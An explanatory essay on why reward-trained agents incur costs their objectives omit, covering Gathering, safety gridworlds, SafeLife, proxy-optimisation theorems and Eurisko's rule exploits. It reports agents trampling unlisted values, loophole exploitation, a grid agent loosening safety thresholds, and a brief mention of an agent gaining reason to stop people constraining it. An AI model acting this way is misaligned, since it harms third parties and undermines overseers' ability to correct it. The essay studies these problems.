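# How game-playing agents trained on reward treat costs to their own units and to others

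## The question and the concepts it needs

*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) describes Gathering, a small video game that researchers at the AI company DeepMind built for experiments. Two software agents move around a shared map and collect apples, which earn them points. Either agent can fire a beam at the other, and an agent hit twice is out of the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no reward.

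That score does not include the other player's losses. The question is when an agent that learns only to score or to win will sacrifice its own units, hurt other players or damage its surroundings.

### Reward, total reward and policy

In this field, an agent is a program that acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step, it observes the situation and takes one of the available actions, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy gives the action to take in each situation it can observe, or a probability for each possible action. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve a policy by trial and error. Training makes an action more likely in a given situation if high reward tends to follow it, without anyone labeling individual actions as right or wrong.

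What training pushes up is the total reward over the run. A common definition, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also adopts, is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, an apple collected a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of an apple collected at once. Training can therefore favour an action that earns nothing now if enough reward follows later. Harm often pays in just this way: knocking out a rival in Gathering brings no points at the moment of the hit, only more apples afterwards.

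In outcome-only training, the reward depends only on the score or on winning and has no term for harm. A chess program typically gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, including losing a piece. A reward that arrives only at the end of a long game gives the agent little information about which moves helped, so designers sometimes add terms for intermediate events, such as a bonus for each kill or a deduction for each death. This is called a shaped reward. The distinction matters here because a deduction makes each death lower the reward directly, even if the death doesn't affect the outcome. Shaped rewards can also teach the wrong behavior. For example, a chess program that earns points for captures may learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

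A loss to someone or something is an unpenalised cost if it does not lower the agent's reward. A proxy objective covers only part of what the designer cares about, so an outcome-only reward is a proxy objective whenever the designer cares about anything besides the result.

### Who bears the cost

The cost may fall on the agent's own units, as when an agent commanding an army sends a scout to certain death to locate the enemy. It may fall on other players with their own goals, like the rival in Gathering. It may also fall on characters and surroundings that do not learn, such as a scripted shopkeeper in a text adventure or a vase in a cleaning robot's path.

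These bearers differ in how much their losses affect the agent. Losing a scout leaves a smaller army, so a reward for winning already discourages the loss, but only to the extent that it affects the result. Another player can shoot back, keep away or stop cooperating. The shopkeeper responds only if the game's author wrote a response, and the vase never does. Other things being equal, we would expect the agent to show the least restraint towards the shopkeeper and the vase. But how much the agent gains from the harm usually differs too, since it may gain a lot from a scout's death and nothing from breaking the vase.

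Calling any of this harm requires comparing what happened with an alternative. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes two accounts of the comparison. On the counterfactual account, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had the agent not taken it. On the causal account, the decision has to be a cause of the harm. The accounts differ when two players fire at the same victim and either shot would have been enough to remove her, because the first shot caused her removal even though she would have been no better off without it. Experiments in games mostly use the counterfactual account, because a computer can run the game again without the agent's actions. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), for example, measures damage by comparing the board an agent leaves with the board that would have existed had it done nothing.

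### Harm as a means, as a by-product and as the aim

Instrumental harm is harm an agent does because it raises the reward the agent can get, such as shooting a rival to have the apples to itself. Incidental harm happens while the agent pursues reward, and the agent would have collected just as much reward without it. For example, a robot that knocks over a vase on its shortest route benefits from taking that route but gains nothing by breaking the vase. The broken vase is also a side effect, meaning a change to the environment that the task did not require and the reward does not account for.

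Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the line between means and by-product an exact form. Suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed another policy π′ instead. In simplified form, the agent intends an outcome Y if

E[G under π] ≤ E[G under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality. E stands for the expected value, and G for whatever the agent maximises. In words: once someone guarantees the outcome, the agent loses nothing by acting differently. Their example is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If the money had been certain anyway, Bob would have left the garage alone, so he intended to collect it. A guarantee that the car would burn anyway would not have changed his mind. The car is a side effect, even though he knew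 what would happen to it.

Two examples with invented numbers illustrate the same reasoning. Suppose an agent in the game Gathering collects 10 apples if its rival is present, 15 if it spends a little time shooting the rival, and 16 if the rival drops out without being shot. If the rival were certain to be absent, the agent would do better not to shoot, so removing the rival was a means to collecting more apples. Now suppose a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. The direct route takes six steps and breaks a vase, while the detour takes eight, so the routes yield 44 and 42 points. If the vase were certain to break anyway, these totals would not change and the robot would still take the direct route, so the breakage was incidental.

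A game's rules are sometimes enough to rule out instrumental harm before anyone trains an agent. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an instrumental control incentive as one that exists when controlling a variable is a means of gaining utility. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal chain runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Gathering has such a chain, because shooting a rival removes it and leaves more apples. Breaking the vase has no effect on the robot's points, so there is no chain in that case. But a chain shows only that harm would increase utility under some set of numbers, and a particular game's actual numbers may make it worthless.

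Harm is not excusable just because it is incidental. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) notes that the law treats a result as intended if it was extremely likely to follow from what a person was trying to achieve, even if they did not want it. This is called oblique intent, a term that goes back to Jeremy Bentham. Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude oblique intent from their definition. Their definition is more useful here because it concerns what would make the agent behave differently, which is a separate question from blame.

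Harm can also be the aim of the game. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so an agent that checkmates its opponent is rewarded for the opponent's loss rather than indifferent to it. The same agent may still be indifferent to its own pieces. Gathering, by contrast, is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. When apples are scarce, it can become a social dilemma, in which each player gains by being selfish but both do worse if both are selfish.

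### Disregard and inability

"Disregard" here means that the agent's objective has no term for the thing harmed, not that the agent intends harm. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observe in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to all the others. For example, if two routes earn the same reward but one knocks over a vase, training only on outcomes gives the agent no reason to prefer the route that leaves the vase standing.

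*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this gap into a set of test games on small grids. Each game has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which is hidden from the agent and measures how well it does what the designers want. In one game, a box stands between the agent and its goal. R gives 50 points for reaching the goal and deducts 1 per step. R* also deducts 5 if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where nobody can move it back. Leike and colleagues call a game in which R and R* differ a specification problem. If the two are identical and the agent still does badly, they call it a robustness problem.

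An agent can do harm even when its objective is good. Its camera may miss the vase, it may have no experience of vases breaking, or it may still be trying things out. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that experiments by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Adding a term to the reward helps against disregard, at least for harms that someone has thought to list, but it does little for a robot that cannot detect the vase.

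An agent can also look considerate because it is unable to do harm. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues found that agents playing Gathering fired less often when they had smaller neural networks. Their explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Rarely doing harm is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless the agent has shown that it can do that harm.

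### How to tell the cases apart

The most direct evidence that harm is instrumental is that it changes when the agent's gain from it changes. Leibo and colleagues found this in Gathering, where experimenters can change how quickly apples grow back. Agents shot each other more as apples became scarcer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, removing the rival brought no benefit, and even far-sighted agents did not learn to do it.

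If an agent does the same amount of harm however much reward the harm earns, the harm may be incidental, or the agent may be unable to perceive or predict it. Retraining the agent with a large enough penalty for the harm can help distinguish these explanations. An agent that can perceive and predict the damage should learn to avoid it where possible, while one that lacks either ability will behave as before.

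The experimenter has to vary how much the agent gains from the harm itself. Lengthening the detour around the vases will make a robot break more of them, even though its gain from breaking one hasn't changed. A cleaner experiment is to make the vase unbreakable and check whether the robot still takes the same route.

Ward and colleagues turn their definition into a test of this kind by fixing an outcome in advance and checking whether the agent changes course. They apply it to CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When experimenters later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so by this test it had not been acting to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. An agent's aims therefore can't be inferred from its reward function alone, since a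 policy can pursue something other than what earned the reward in training.

The test can also give misleading results. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make C-4. It seems more likely that the extra sentence changed how the model handled the whole request. It is hard to fix one outcome for a language model without changing other things, because the experimenter has to describe the change in words that the model then reads.

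### Why researchers use games, and what games leave out

In a game, the experimenters write the reward themselves, so they know exactly what the agent trained on. They can run the same game thousands of times with a single number changed. They can also count the harm, such as shots fired per unit of playing time, boxes stuck in corners, or patterns missing from a board. Leike and colleagues add that very simple games limit confounding factors and serve as a minimal safety check, because a method that fails on a small grid is unlikely to behave safely somewhere more complicated. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that a method will be safe in those settings.

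Wainwright and Eckersley press that point, arguing that small hand-made games invite "safety by overfitting", in which a method learns to be harmless in one layout and nowhere else. Their environment, SafeLife, generates its levels automatically and fills them with patterns of living cells that grow, die and spread by fixed rules, so one careless move can have distant effects. The agent neither gains nor loses reward for disturbing some of these patterns, and the experimenters measure damage to those separately from the score. Researchers still use the older grids. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) evaluates agents on five of them, alongside text scenarios that put the same hazards into office tasks such as a database migration.

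The evidence is also split by who or what is harmed. Leike and colleagues left multi-agent problems out of their set, and the first version of SafeLife has only one agent. Evidence about damage to objects such as vases therefore comes largely from different games, with different measures of harm, than evidence about harm to rivals, and a result about one may not apply to the other.

Two limitations apply however a game is designed. First, nobody has written down R* outside a game. Leike and colleagues tailored theirs to each grid, and they point out that in real applications it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes to see. Second, a pawn, a scripted shopkeeper and a green cell in SafeLife have no welfare or interests for an agent to ignore, and giving up a pawn for a winning attack is good chess. The counts in these experiments stand in for harm to beings that can suffer,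 which is fair only where the agent's objective would omit the suffering in the same way it omits the pawn.

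## Why a cost left out of the objective gets incurred

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for each step. One path takes four steps and crosses a farmer's field, trampling the crop. The other takes eight steps and goes round the field. The reward has no term for the crop, so the short path is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points and the long one 10 − 8 = 2. An agent that has learned the game well will trample the crop. The damage is incidental, since the agent would take the same path if nothing grew there.

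If the designer subtracts a penalty p for trampling, the short path is worth 6 − p. The paths tie when p is 4, and above 4 the agent goes round. A penalty of 3 doesn't change the agent's choice, because the short path is still worth 3 points against 2. If crossing damages the crop only half the time, the expected penalty is p/2 and the threshold doubles to 8.

The threshold depends only on the agent's four extra steps, at 1 point each, and not on the farmer's loss. A penalty of 5 will protect a crop worth 100 points to the farmer, but it will also make the agent give up 4 points to save a crop worth 1.

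If the path round the field also takes four steps, both paths are worth 6 and the agent is indifferent between them. Which one it learns may depend on which it tried first, so whether it tramples the crop is a matter of chance. In this case, any penalty above zero for trampling the crop is enough to keep it off the field.

### From indifference to damage

The field game is a small example of the indifference Amodei and colleagues describe. They argue that an agent whose objective covers only one part of a large environment may cause major disruption to the rest for "even a tiny advantage" in its task. If going round the field lost the agent just a hundredth of a point more than crossing it, the best policy would still be to trample the crop every time. A designer who thinks of the crop can penalise trampling, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every possible disruption.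 Their other examples are a robot that shorts out an electrical socket and one that damages the walls.

Indifference doesn't necessarily lead to harm, since a change made for unrelated reasons could leave people better off. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want. This is plausible for a furnished office or a sown field, which people have arranged, but less so for a place nobody has arranged. It also doesn't provide an estimate of the damage.

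*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a different reason to expect harm. In its model, everything people value draws on the same limited resources, so an agent can get more of what its objective includes by taking resources from what the objective leaves out.

### The model and its first theorem

In this model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Each number measures an attribute, which is an aspect of the world that a person cares about. The person's true utility U(s) is continuous and increases with each attribute.

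Resources limit which states are possible. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises with every attribute, so having more of any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute i also has a minimum value bᵢ.

The person gives a robot a proxy objective P that depends on only J of the L attributes. P is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes. The robot then changes the world step by step, by any route through the feasible states, until P approaches its highest feasible value.

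By Theorem 1, if the states in this process converge to some final state s*, then every attribute k that the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum value, s*ₖ = bₖ.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the process settles at s* while some unmentioned attribute k is still above its floor. Lower that attribute by a small amount ε, and write eₖ for the list with 1 in place k and 0 everywhere else. The proxy doesn't depend on attribute k, so it stays the same, but the change frees some of the budget:

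P(s* − εeₖ) = P(s*) and C(s* − εeₖ) < C(s*) ≤ 0.

Because C is continuous, there is now room to raise some mentioned attribute j by a small amount δ without breaking the constraint:

C(s* − εeₖ + δeⱼ) ≤ 0.

P rises with attribute j, so the feasible state s* − εeₖ + δeⱼ has a higher proxy value than s*. This contradicts the assumption that the robot had finished optimising.

The philosopher Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof of Theorem 1 never uses the person's true utility. The theorem therefore also covers proxies that are merely correlated with what people want, but it does not establish any harm on its own. Establishing harm also requires knowing how much the unmentioned attributes matter.

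### An example with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires the squares of the attributes to add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest.

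Take zero as the floor for every attribute, and suppose the system starts with little revenue and engagement but high diversity and well-being, at (1, 1, 7, 7). These starting numbers are invented, and they use up the whole budget, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. If the robot raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers diversity and well-being equally, it passes through these states:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | True utility |
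|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting value. Someone who checked only the first three states would conclude that the proxy worked well. The worst trade is the last one, from (7, 7, 1, 1) to the final state, where the proxy gains about 0.14 and true utility loses almost 1.9.

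To explain the turning point, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra true utility it yields per unit of budget, or ∂U/∂sᵢ divided by ∂C/∂sᵢ. In this example it equals 1/(2sᵢ), so the more of an attribute there already is, the less true utility the same resources add. At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 1/2 and diversity 1/14, so moving resources from diversity to revenue raises true utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities equal 1/10. Beyond that point, the robot keeps moving resources to attributes where they add less true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example with every possible pair of attributes as the proxy, and in each case true utility eventually fell below its starting value.

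### How large the loss can become

With floors at zero, the recommender cannot do worse than lose all its diversity and well-being. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which low enough floors make the loss as large as one likes. Call optimisation u-costly if it brings true utility down to u or lower (or, if the process never settles, keeps returning it to such levels). The theorem is an equivalence between two statements:

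- For every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every u, every proxy of the permitted kind and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the floor bₖ is below B.

A set of this kind is compact if it is closed and bounded, meaning it includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity. The condition therefore requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or worth less than u.

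Because the set of states with true utility of at least u is compact, the proxy has a maximum value on that set. If an attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough, the robot can lower it a little further than in the state that reaches this maximum and use the freed budget to push the proxy higher. A robot that fully optimises the proxy therefore ends up in a state with true utility below u.

Lowering the floors alone would not produce this result in the recommender example. The constraint squares each attribute, so a diversity of −3 uses as much of the budget as a diversity of 3, and pushing diversity below zero would free no resources. The example illustrates Theorem 1, but once attributes can be negative, its constraint breaks the assumption that C rises with every attribute.

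A constraint that Neth uses does produce the unbounded loss. True utility is the sum of two attributes, x and y, but the proxy is x alone. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If y has a floor of 0, the robot ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true utility of about 4.25. With a floor of −10, x rises to about 4.32 and true utility falls to about −5.7. With a floor of −100, x is still about 4.32, but true utility is about −95.7. However far the floor is lowered below 0, the robot gains less than 0.1 in x.

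Neth argues that compactness is nevertheless both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the theorem only describes what would happen if floors were low. Starting from (2, 2) with a floor of 0, true utility in Neth's example rises from 4 to 4.25, so fully optimising the proxy leaves the person slightly better off. The condition is also too strong, since it excludes any utility function with a lower limit. One can squeeze x + y into the range between 0 and 1 without changing which states are better than which. The proxy then misleads the robot exactly as before, but compactness fails.

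Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that fully optimising the proxy never reaches the best state. Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Actual Balance implies that fully optimising the proxy leaves the person worse off than doing nothing.

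Actual Balance is sufficient for such a loss but not necessary. In the recommender example, the best state with zero diversity has a true utility of 17.3, above the starting value of 16, and so does the best state with zero well-being. The condition therefore fails at (1, 1, 7, 7), yet true utility still drops to 14.1 because both attributes fall to zero together. Neth's conditions are still more useful than compactness for judging when an agent will do damage, because they depend on how much the omitted attributes contribute now and do not require imagining an unlimited catastrophe.

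### When the omitted cost is not incurred

The model's strongest assumption is that every attribute competes for the same budget. If lowering an unmentioned attribute frees nothing the robot can use, the proof of Theorem 1 fails at its first step. The robot is then like the agent with two equal paths, and any damage is accidental. Even when attributes compete, harm isn't guaranteed. In another of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Optimising the proxy drives x to its floor, which is what the person would have wanted, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and uses the same resources.

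The model also leaves out cases where harming others reduces the agent's own reward. If unhappy users abandon the recommender, for example, it loses advertising revenue. A robot that maximises revenue then has a reason to stop lowering users' well-being before it reaches its minimum. It will stop at the level that earns the most, which may be far below the level people would choose.

The field game can show when such a reaction is strong enough. If the agent makes the trip repeatedly and the farmer responds to trampling by permanently fencing off the goal, trampling earns 6 points once, while going round earns 2 points per trip. The discounted total for going round is 2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor from one trip to the next, so going round is better if γ is above 2/3. Cooperation can be worthwhile for the same reason when players meet repeatedly. But the threat of a fence protects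 the crop only if the farmer can build one, and an agent that could stop the farmer from building it would have a new reason to do so.

Harm also depends on how hard the agent optimises. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser of adjustable strength k. It multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(k × value), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the paths across and round the field start out equally likely, the probability of trampling is 1/(1 + e^(−4k)), which is 50 percent at k = 0, about 60 percent at k = 0.1 and 98 percent at k = 1. A weaker optimiser does less damage here, but it also takes the short path less often.

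The recommender's rise and fall is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments in 2023, where stronger optimisation of a proxy first improved true performance and then reduced it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new cases.

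Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without dividing the world into attributes. They imagine an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. A designer can patch that fault, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to exclude in advance. Under their assumptions, making a very capable agent safe requires an impractical amount of information about what people want.

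The main theorem relies heavily on one of those assumptions, that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. But people can usually generalise, since someone who knows that breaking one vase is bad will guess the same about the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

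They also show that limited optimisation can be useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the agent for moving away from a set of baseline policies chosen without knowledge of the environment. With this penalty, and provided that some baseline policies can turn out better than others, some proxy does better than the baseline at some strength of optimisation, however little information the proxy carries. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its starting point or by stopping training early. The theorem establishes that a good strength exists, but not how to find it.

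### Mentioning a cost without giving it enough weight

Cross and colleagues study proxies that include every attribute, an obvious response to Theorem 1, but still go wrong because they weigh the attributes differently from the person. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the feasible states are bounded, then for any state on this frontier, some proxy that rises with every attribute leads the agent there. So if the person values some frontier state very little, at least one such proxy leads to a bad result.

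Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant kitchen on a fixed budget. Its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. With some weightings, it will still sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve as many cheap meals as it can.

Suppose the proxy in the recommender example includes diversity and well-being but gives each a tenth of the weight of revenue and engagement. The proxy is then highest at about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), where true utility is 15.5. That is slightly above the 14.1 that results from leaving out diversity and well-being, but still below the starting value of 16. At half weight, true utility reaches 19.0. Too small a weight still has some effect here because resources can move gradually, whereas in the field game a penalty of 3 has none.

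Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that bad proxies exist, not how often training would produce one. Estimating that would require knowing which proxies training tends to favour.

### Externalities and incomplete contracts

Economists call the farmer's loss a negative externality, a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and note that there is no need to prevent a side effect everyone likes.

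*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) relates the problem to a basic result of welfare economics. If people can trade everything that matters to them, including effects on third parties, and markets are perfectly competitive, then in the resulting outcome no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the field game, the farmer would have a right to sell passage. The agent saves 4 points by crossing, so it would pay up to 4 points. A farmer who would lose 1 point would accept, while a farmer who would lose 10 would refuse, and the agent would go round.

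Without such a market, the agent crosses in both cases. A penalty equal to the farmer's loss makes the agent choose the same path as the trade would. The farmer's loss is a better guide to setting the penalty than the threshold of 4, which is only the level at which the agent's behaviour changes.

The comparison also shows a gap in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which defines true utility as the utility of the person who gives the robot its objective. If that person doesn't care about farmers, the robot could trample the crop even if its proxy captured everything that person wanted. A complete objective protects third parties only if the person who sets it cares about them, or if true utility is defined to include their interests.

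Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the economics of contracts to explain why designers leave things out of a reward. A complete contract would specify what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every circumstance, writing more terms is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. Reward designers face similar obstacles. They overlook side effects, engineering takes time, and nobody knows how to make a system learn some of the things they would like to reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would have to define the right reward for every pairing of an input with an output.

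Contract theory also offers the remedy of rewarding the measurable task less. The economists Holmström and Milgrom, whom Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite, give the example of paying teachers a fixed salary so that they do not neglect creative problem-solving for test preparation. In the field game, the measurable task is speed. If each step takes away 0.25 points instead of 1, the paths are worth 9 and 8, and the penalty needed to protect the crop falls from 4 to 1. The agent has less incentive to be quick, but a small or imprecise penalty is more likely to work.

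The analogy fails in situations the contract does not mention. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot that earns reward for moving boxes with a human worker paid per box. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it even though her contract does not mention vases. She expects to lose money, reputation or peace of mind if she breaks it, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the agreement. Nothing adds such terms to the robot's reward. A simple rule against breaking things would not solve the problem, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need.

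### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two ways of changing their model so that optimisation helps. One gives the robot access to the full state of the world and requires it to keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. If the proxy equals true utility when those attributes are held fixed, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. Penalties for side effects are meant to approximate this requirement.

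The guarantee prevents losses, but it can also leave the robot unable to improve anything. From (1, 1, 7, 7) in the recommender example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of budget. Revenue and engagement are already at their best combination for the remaining 2 units, so the robot cannot improve them. The rule also keeps it from reaching the best state, because that would require giving up some diversity and well-being.

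The other remedy is to let the person update the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This does not help in the worst case, because a wasteful robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a little revenue before anyone could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an attribute the proxy omits only to raise one it includes. If the person puts the J most sensitive attributes into the proxy, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. The person has to update the proxy often enough to keep the changes between updates small.

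In the recommender example, revenue and engagement are the right proxy at the start, when their sensitivity is 1/2. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all attributes are equally sensitive, and the person should switch the robot off. When both remedies are combined, the result no longer depends on luck in the path taken. If the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps the rest constant, the process converges to the best feasible state.

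Neth objects that the person needed a proxy because they lacked the knowledge this requires. To compute the sensitivities, they must be able to measure every attribute and know how much each contributes to true utility. Neth suggests a less demanding rule: optimise the best proxy available, stop when things start to get worse, and try to build a better one. This rule requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but it doesn't guarantee reaching the best state.

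Even that can be hard to know, because damage may appear only after a delay, or a decline may have an unrelated cause. The robot also has to let people switch it off. In the recommender example, stopping at the right moment means noticing when the losses in diversity and well-being begin to outweigh the gains in revenue and engagement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure.

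## Sacrificing one's own units to win

A reward for winning gives an agent more or less reason to protect its own units, depending on the rules of the game. An early, often retold example is Eurisko, a program that Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered in two war-game tournaments, in 1981 and 1982.

### The 1981 fleet

The tournaments used Traveller, a science-fiction game with hundreds of pages of rules for designing and fighting warships. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet, and the fleets then met in knockout rounds. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes about 50 choices for each ship, such as armour thickness and engine size. He writes that most battles were tactically trivial because the designs of the two fleets decided them.

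Eurisko began with a fleet of 20 large ships that Lenat supplied. It changed the design at random, simulated a battle, compared the winning fleet with the losing one and recorded rules that would have picked the winner. These rules then guided its next changes. Eurisko preferred whichever fleet won, however many ships that fleet lost. In this respect its method resembled outcome-only training, although it was not reinforcement learning.

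Most other entrants also brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's final fleet had 96, and 75 of those were slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. Lenat gives approximate numbers for a typical battle:

| Point in the battle | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After one exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After two exchanges | 70 | 11 |
| After four exchanges | 46 | 1 |

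By the end of the fourth exchange, Eurisko had lost 50 ships, or 52 percent of its fleet, and its opponent had lost 19, or 95 percent. Eurisko had lost more than two and a half ships for each one it sank, but both sides had the same budget. If each spent all of it, Eurisko's ships cost on average about a fifth as much as the enemy's. A fifth exchange destroyed the last enemy ship.

The tournament made these losses matter even less, because the organisers restored a winning fleet to full strength before the next round. If losses had carried over, Eurisko would have started its second battle with 46 ships, and a design that won by absorbing heavy losses would have looked much worse. In *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!*, an online discussion among Traveller players, one contributor doubts that a fleet so dependent on disposable fuel tanks could win a long campaign. Another replies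 that winning tournament fleets were good for a single duel against a fleet with an equal budget, a kind of battle real navies almost never fight.

The rules also put no value on the imaginary crews, which mattered only because a ship needed enough people to fight. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post that lists the fleet ship by ship, gives each of the 75 main ships a crew of 131, so fifty of them would have carried 6,550 people. A hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. Lenat reports that Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, and the ship fought on as before. With only 99 on board, it would have left 10. The two extra people reduced the deaths from 89 to 1, but Eurisko had a reason to add them only because a ship with 10 people could not fight properly.

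### From repairing damaged ships to sinking them

In 1981, saving damaged ships was useful. Lenat's fleet included a small, fast type of ship that almost no enemy weapon could hit. If a battle went badly, he could leave one in the front line, withdraw the rest for repairs and then start the battle again. He explained this to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

The organisers then changed the rules and prohibited repairs. In another paper from 1983, Lenat mentions that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not lower the whole fleet's agility, a measure of how well ships can dodge.

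In that sentence, Lenat does not explain how the rules calculated a fleet's agility. Suppose a fleet was only as agile as its least agile ship, and a hit reduced one ship in a fleet of 50 from an agility of 6 to 2. All 50 ships would become easier to hit. Sinking the damaged ship would remove 2 percent of the fleet and bring the other 49 ships back to 6. The loss would be worthwhile if the extra agility saved more than one ship's worth of fighting strength during the rest of the battle.

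The tactic resembles a rule of thumb that Lenat discusses in the same passage, which is to take an operation on two things and try it on one thing twice. This turns multiplication into squaring, and it would turn one ship firing on another into a ship firing on itself.

Sinking the ship was instrumental harm, because the only reason to do it was that the ship slowed the others. The objective in both years was to win, but destroying a damaged ship served that objective only after the organisers prohibited repairs and made agility important. While repairs were allowed, there was reason to preserve a damaged ship.

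### How well documented the story is

The evidence for the 1981 losses comes from Lenat's account, written two years later. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports the same result for the first battle, but Johnson interviewed Lenat and quoted his writing, so this is not independent confirmation.

The account of the self-sinking ships is less certain. In his sentence from 1983, Lenat does not say whether the 1982 fleet used the tactic in a match, or how often. He leaves the tactic out of his history of the tournaments in *EURISKO*, and Johnson also omits it. The claim that Eurisko went on to win with it comes from an interview Lenat gave the journalist Malcolm Gladwell decades later. *How David Beats Goliath*, a blog post on game design, quotes Gladwell's article, in which Lenat calls Eurisko's solutions "socially horrifying".

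That article also describes the first fleet as a thousand defenceless ships that could not move. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them heavily armoured. According to Lenat's 1983 account, the 1982 fleet had very fast ships with almost no armour. The later article seems to have mixed up the two fleets.

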